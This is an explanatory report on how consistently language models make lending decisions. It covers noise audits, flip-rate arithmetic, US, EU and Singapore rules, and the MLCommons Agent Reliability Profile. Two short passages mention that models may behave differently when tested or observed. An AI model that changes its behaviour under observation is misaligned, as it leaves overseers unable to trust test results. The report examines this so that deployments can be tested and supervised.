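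Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10 percent, but the averages were 48 percent at one firm and 60 percent at the other. Professionals with at least five years in the job differed about as much, by 46 and 62 percent. The researchers didn't tell participants the purpose of the exercise, so that they would not confer. This was a precaution because people, as language models can, may behave differently in a test.

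The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* reports that 48 underwriters took part in 2015. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43 percent between claims adjusters valuing identical claims. With a 55 percent difference, one underwriter might charge the electrician 1,000 dollars to insure the van and another 1,760. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

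These figures compare different people. The closest parallel to a model that receives the same file twice is one person who judges the same case twice. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers who estimated, on two separate days, how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71 percent on average. Kahneman and colleagues also cite pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice, with a correlation of only 0.61 between the two ratings.

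An applicant usually gets whichever officer is free, so differences between officers matter as well as each officer's own inconsistency. If one model replaces 50 officers, the differences between officers disappear, and the only variation left is in the model's answers across repeated runs and different wordings of the prompt.

Recent comparisons of models with professionals don't give either side a general advantage:

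- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models judging the quality of answers agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86 percent of the time at temperature 1. Different models agreed with each other 76 percent of the time, and earlier studies had reported 66 and 81 percent agreement between people. The human figures come from other tasks, and the fair comparison for them is the 76 percent.
- *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Everyone agreed where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules were silent, the examiners split between two defensible readings, and 22 of the models came close to the majority's.
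- *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) examined decisions about disability certification. Neither the models nor the human experts granted support in line with their own assessments of how well the person functioned.

The bar exam shows that agreement has a drawback. The models were more uniform than the examiners, but they almost never adopted a reading of the rules that one trained examiner found convincing. None of these studies had loan officers and models decide the same credit files twice. A bank can do this itself by including its model in a noise audit of its loan officers. It doesn't need to know the right decisions, because the audit measures only how far the answers differ.

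### Is "no worse than people" a good standard?

The strongest argument for accepting a model that is at least as consistent as people is that people are usually the alternative. If a bank rejects a model with a 4 percent flip rate and keeps officers who would disagree on 20 percent of the same files, it treats applicants more arbitrarily than the model would have. A human benchmark also gives the bank a threshold it can measure, which "consistent enough" does not.

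But nobody had chosen to accept the level of disagreement that the audits found among staff, and the executives at both firms concluded that it was intolerable. A bank that adopted the same level as its standard for models would be deliberately permitting a fault that the firms had only just discovered.

The alternatives to a language model include simple formulas as well as people. Kahneman and colleagues recommend what they call reasoned rules, in which an expert picks six to eight variables that clearly bear on the outcome, such as assets and liabilities, and gives them equal weight. They report that in many settings such rules are about as accurate as statistical models built from past outcomes. A language model that is more consistent than the officers may still perform worse than a formula that the bank could write in a week.

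The same amount of inconsistency can do more harm in a model than in a group of loan officers, because one officer's odd reaction to a certain phrase affects a few hundred applicants, while a model's affects all of them. A bank that runs its own model also has little reason to accept variation between identical runs, since it can now remove that variation at low cost.

People also contribute more than consistency. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a company whose loan officers see a model's recommendation before deciding on small-business loans. The officers added more to profits when the decision used soft information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, and less when their own interests might conflict with the company's. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026), a study of automated car lending, proposes that lenders keep human underwriters as a safeguard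 for when conditions change in ways not covered by a model's training data. A model that is as consistent as the officers in a calm year could still do much worse than they would in a crisis.

The human level is therefore a better minimum than target. A bank should hardly ever accept a model that is less consistent than its staff on the same files, and it should demand more consistency wherever it can get it cheaply. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes his definition of noise as "the variability where you don't want it", so the bank should mind variation less on close cases.

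### Stakes, reversibility and autonomy

A bank can work out a first estimate of the error rate it can tolerate by dividing the yearly loss it is willing to accept by the number of decisions and the cost of each error:

tolerable rate = accepted loss / (decisions × cost per error)

The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the amount of testing required grows with the stakes. The last column gives the number of runs without a failure needed to support the rate with 95 percent confidence.

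| Decision | Cost per error | Decisions a year | Accepted loss | Tolerable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $10 | 100,000 | $10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Van loan | $1,300 | 100,000 | $130,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Large irreversible payment | $1 million | 10,000 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

The formula uses the error rate, not the flip rate. Where a right answer exists and the model usually gives it, the flip rate is about twice the error rate, because either of the two runs can be the wrong one. A flip rate of 2 percent on clear files points to random errors in about 1 percent of decisions, and the bank can learn this without checking any answers. To find errors that the model repeats every time, the bank still has to compare a sample of decisions with expert judgment.

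Testing alone can't show that a model meets the strictest limits. Rabanser and colleagues mention an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. For a million-dollar payment, a bank would do better to cap the amount an agent can send or require a second approval than to run 300,000 tests.

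The cost of an error also depends on whether someone can undo it. A bank can reclaim a mistaken refund from a customer's next bill, but it can seldom recover a payment to a fraudster. It can also reconsider a good applicant it refused, but lenders almost never learn what happened to the people they rejected, as Kahneman and colleagues note. The bank will therefore correct few wrong refusals unless applicants can easily appeal or officers review a random sample. The formula also includes only the bank's own loss. An electrician who can't work without a van may lose far more than the 900 dollars the bank gives up, and the law may set limits that don't follow from the bank's calculation.

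Less inconsistency is tolerable when an agent works autonomously, because there is no person who might catch its errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 percent of its drafts, and an officer who checks every draft catches nine in ten of them. Customers then receive errors 1 percent of the time. If the officer stops checking, the agent's own error rate must fall to 1 percent to give customers the same result.

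A bank can use the supervised period to collect the evidence it needs for that step. If the officers handle 100 van loans a working day alongside the model, they will have compared 3,000 decisions after six weeks, enough to support a limit of 0.1 percent if they find no errors. The officers have to write down their own decision before they see the model's, because otherwise they may just agree with it. The bank has to restart the count whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the tools.

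## What regulators and assurance schemes require

The main American and European rules set no numerical limit on errors that a bank could compare with its own. They do affect how a bank tests a model, explains its refusals of credit and responds to model updates. But several of the newest texts impose no duties on banks, and the European provision on consistency does not apply to lending until December 2027.

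### American guidance that leaves language models out

From 2011, American banks followed guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

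At the same time, the agencies withdrew a handbook for examiners, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers statistical credit scores, but it would not cover a language model that a bank used to replace one.

When a language model reads the documents and a separate program makes the decision, the guidance does not cover the language model, although a misread figure can change the decision. The guidance covers the program if it is a statistical credit score, but not if it is a simple rule with no statistical theory behind it, such as declining anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income.

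According to the footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for such a model, as for any tool outside the guidance. Even for models within its scope, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

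A bank could voluntarily apply the same principles to a language model. They include testing a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, watching for changes in clients or markets, and doing further analysis before using it for a new purpose. Before using a lending model for investment advice, for example, a bank would have to check whether the model is as cautious there as it is in lending. But the guidance was written for models that normally give the same output for the same input. Its suggested tests, such as trying data from another period, would not reveal that a model gives different answers for the same file.

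### What OCC examiners look for

The OCC addressed this gap on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe. But the OCC recognizes that a single validation may not be enough if a system's outputs vary from run to run, or if updates, prompts or vendor changes alter its behaviour.

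National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that the framework also encourages testing that accounts for different behaviour on similar prompts. Examiners therefore have a reason to ask whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated and when the same case is described differently.

The level of scrutiny depends on the use. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers, based on factors such as the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it and how much the system does alone. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. A model that decides the electrician's loan by itself would probably be in the highest tier, and one that advises a loan officer would probably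 be in the second. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* points out that the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier. The bank therefore still has to decide how many repeated runs are enough.

In September, Hsu and colleagues wrote that the exclusion in SR 26-2 had left a vacuum in supervisory expectations. The OCC has since filled part of it for the banks it supervises. Before the framework appeared, the three federal agencies were already asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit agents' decisions and how they can shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could answer all three questions well and still give different decisions on identical loan files.

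### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, also require American lenders that refuse credit to notify the applicant of the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must reflect the factors that the lender actually considered. These requirements still apply when the lender uses AI. According to Legal 500, the OCC's risk tiers depend partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices.

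Suppose the bank refuses the electrician's loan, citing high debts, but a second run on the same file would have approved it. The stated reason may still be accurate. If the model approves 60 percent of runs when debt payments take up 35 percent of income, and 95 percent when they take up 25 percent, the debts do reduce the chance of approval. But if it approves 60 percent of runs at both levels, the debts made no difference and the notice is wrong, even if the model gave "high debts" as its reason. The bank can tell which is true by changing the debt figure and running each version many times.

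Even an accurate reason for a denial can mislead the applicant if the notice leaves out that the result depended on a random draw. An electrician who reads that their debts were too high may spend a year paying them down, when the same application would have had a 60 percent chance of success if resubmitted the next morning.

The reasons can also vary when the decision does not. A model might refuse a file in every run, but output the debts as the main reason in half of the runs and the late payment in the other half. The flip rate of its decisions is then zero, but its main reason differs in 50 percent of paired runs. An applicant who wants to improve the next application would get different advice depending on the run. A lender should therefore measure the flip rate for both reasons and decisions.

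The notice is hardest to defend when the decision depends on how the file is presented. If the model approves 95 percent of runs when the income comes first in the file and 20 percent when the late payment does, page order affects the result more than most facts about the applicant. To fix this, the bank has to change the system, not just the notice. For example, it could have a fixed rule decide from the extracted facts. The bank could then give a figure in the notice that the applicant can dispute.

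### Consistency in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

The phrase "in those respects" narrows the duty. Suppose a model decides 95 percent of loan files correctly every month, but gets different files wrong each time it runs. Its accuracy is consistent, but its decisions are not repeatable. Another model might always repeat its decisions but fall from 95 to 85 percent accuracy in a recession. On a literal reading, the second model has the greater problem under Article 15. Invariance to description might still matter as part of robustness, if robustness includes withstanding harmless changes in wording.

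The appropriate level also depends on the system's purpose. Recital 74 of the EU AI Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, says that systems should perform consistently in light of their intended purpose. A regulator could therefore expect more from a model that refuses loans than from one that sorts job applications into folders for a recruiter to read in full.

Article 15 itself contains no minimum score. It directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and the measures they used (activeMind.legal, *Article 15*). If a provider declared 92 percent accuracy, the article would not specify whether that is enough for lending.

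Technical standards may eventually give more detail. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will explain how providers can meet their obligations. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Until then, providers have to justify their own choice of tests and thresholds.

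The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For creditworthiness assessment, they now begin on 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The date is fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late.

Systems in use before that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives a bank a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes. A bank that replaces its language model in 2028 may well bring the system under the Act. It is less clear whether a small update by the model's provider, or a move to different chips, would do the same. Zhang and Chu found that even a change of chip can alter some decisions.

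### Singapore's checks before each action

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has concentrated on controlling agents while they work. In July 2026 it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with industry partners. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, SAFR is a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, the authority it has been given, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before the agent acts. It also keeps an audit log that shows any later tampering.

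These runtime checks can contain some effects of inconsistency. If an agent correctly prepares a 15,000-dollar payment for the electrician's van in one run and enters 150,000 dollars in another, a payment limit can stop the second. But if the agent has authority to approve or decline an application, the checks would let it approve in one run and decline in another. The bank would still need to test the agent repeatedly on the same application to find that inconsistency.

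### The Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed proposal for testing agents in finance is the Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, which is asking for comments. The profile is a signed record of what one deployment may do and how well the evidence supports that claim. The proposal's lead author, Hsu, was previously acting head of the OCC.

Each Profile makes a bounded claim, meaning that the agent works reliably under stated conditions and that the claim lapses outside them. Hsu and colleagues write the conditions for a deployment D as

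S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is how much the agent does alone, O is the setting in which it works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. T is one of the five tiers introduced earlier. The agent only reads or suggests (T0), helps with single actions that a person starts (T1), needs approval for each important action (T2), handles the whole task but asks for help when necessary (T3), or acts without approval inside software limits (T4).

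The table shows what a Profile for the electrician's bank might contain. The details are invented, but the structure follows the draft.

| Part of the Profile | Entry for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | T2: an officer approves every entry into the bank's systems |
| Setting | Vehicle loans of up to $25,000 for self-employed people in one country |
| Permitted actions | Read credit records, calculate the debt ratio, draft a recommendation, save approved entries |
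| Prohibited actions | Pay out money, contact applicants, change its own permissions |
| Controls | Read-only access to customer data, an approval step, a log of every tool call |
| Validity | One month, or until an important change |

A tester can try to disprove each part. If the agent starts work on a mortgage application instead of stopping, the claim about its setting fails. If its login would let it pay out money, the claim about permitted actions fails, even if the agent has never tried to do so.

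The autonomy claim depends on the officer as well as the software. If the log shows that an officer approved 200 applications in a row, taking four seconds over each, the bank should classify the agent as T3 under the draft, even if it configured the agent as T2, because nobody is really reviewing the agent's work. The bank can also insert false entries, such as an inflated income, to see how many the officer catches, and block them before they have any effect. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which approval times or catch rates should separate the two tiers.

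### Floors that the bank sets

A floor is a minimum result that the deployment must reach. If the deployment misses any floor, the bank can't issue the Profile, however good the average performance is. The draft gives the example of an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime. Its floors include never inventing facts, never attempting a regulatory filing, and recognizing cases outside its setting at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", for which the draft gives no figure.

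The bank might require the loan agent to attempt no payments, give correct income and debt figures in at least 99 percent of runs, and have a flip rate of no more than 2 percent on clear files. The draft would require the bank to set these thresholds before testing, so that it could not relax them after a bad result. The draft would not include a way to judge whether 2 percent is strict enough.

The tests have to include repeated runs. Hsu and colleagues recommend separately reporting success across runs, consistency across equivalent inputs, and resistance to disturbances, so that a strong result on one doesn't obscure a weak result on another. They leave the number of runs to the test plan and list how many are needed as a topic for further research.

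The Profile also states who produced the evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles it from documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor does. Each of the four parts of the claim (autonomy, setting, actions and controls) has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. If an independent assessor has tested the loan agent's permitted actions but the bank has only documents to show that the controls work, the Profile is Level 1 overall.

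A higher level means more independent evidence, not a stricter standard. A bank that set a maximum flip rate of 20 percent could earn Level 3 if an outside assessor confirmed a rate of 18 percent. A bank that set a limit of 1 percent but did its own tests would have only Level 2. Anyone relying on a Profile therefore needs to read the floors as well as the level. The draft proposes separate benchmark tests for comparing agents across banks, run in a shared environment with hidden cases, though these may show less about how an agent behaves in one bank's systems.

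The Profile also does not cover fairness, explanations or compliance with consumer law. A loan agent could have a valid Profile at the highest level even if the bank's refusal notices gave the wrong reasons.

### Retesting when something changes

A Profile expires at the end of its stated period, which is one month in both of the draft's worked examples. It would normally lapse sooner if the model were given a new type of task or a more dangerous permission, if an important control were removed, or if the model changed in a way that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. The draft counts the hosting platform as part of the deployment, so moving the same model to another machine could also require a new test.

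If the bank uses a model through a provider's service, the provider may update it without the bank's involvement, and the bank cannot respond to a change it doesn't know about. The OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of important changes, according to National Law Review. If the contract also kept the old version available for a few weeks, the bank could test both versions on the same files.

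Such a comparison has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose the old version approves a file with probability p and the new one with probability q. One run of each will disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Subtracting the average of the two versions' own flip rates gives

(p + q − 2pq) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If the update lowers the approval probability from 90 to 80 percent, the two versions disagree in 26 percent of paired runs. This is only one percentage point above the average of their own flip rates, which are 18 and 32 percent. A bank that looked only at disagreements could therefore easily miss the change, which is much easier to see in the approval rate's ten-point fall.

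The reverse can also happen. Suppose the old version has a 50 percent chance of approving each file, and the update raises this to 90 percent for half the files and lowers it to 10 percent for the rest. The overall approval rate stays at 50 percent, but the update adds 16 percentage points to the rate of disagreement. The bank therefore needs both measures and should check them separately for each type of applicant.

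Retesting can be a large job when many agents share one platform. In the draft, a platform can have its own Profile, and the agents built on it inherit its controls. If an important change voids the platform's Profile, the agents' Profiles are void too. A bank with 200 agents and 300 test runs for each would have to repeat 60,000 runs. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking which components each agent uses, so that a change to one tool affects only the agents that depend on it.

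### What developers promise

Developers publish model cards and system cards that report a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations, but these documents give a bank little assurance about repeated decisions. Hsu and colleagues would accept them as supporting evidence, but not as a substitute for testing the deployment, because the developer chose the test conditions and the bank chose the prompt, tools and permissions.

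Some developers also publish how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes the aim that the model behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. If Claude met this aim, a clean test record would be better evidence of what it does in real use. But a model could meet the aim and still give different answers to the same loan file from one run to the next, provided its answers varied in the same way in tests and in real use.

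### Who sets the number

SR 26-2 gives an asset figure, 30 billion dollars, for the size of bank to which it is most relevant, but no figure for acceptable error or inconsistency. The OCC's framework has no required score, and Article 15 leaves the acceptable level to be justified for each system. The Agent Reliability Profile requires minimum results, but the institution chooses them. It comes closest of these texts to requiring a number, because a bank could not issue a tested Profile without stating what counts as a pass.

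Regulators have a good reason not to set one maximum flip rate for all lenders. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the lender's files were borderline, and its flip rate was about 4 percent. If a second lender used the same model but 20 percent of its files were borderline, its flip rate would be about 10 percent. A limit of 5 percent would allow the model at the first lender and forbid it at the second, even though the model treats the same file in the same way at both. The second lender could comply by turning away applicants whose cases are often borderline, such as the self-employed.

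A limit that applied only to clear files would avoid this, but someone would have to define "clear". If banks defined it themselves, they would be tempted to label every file whose decision flips as borderline. A regulator could prevent that by requiring banks to classify the files before testing, using default risk estimated from past loans.
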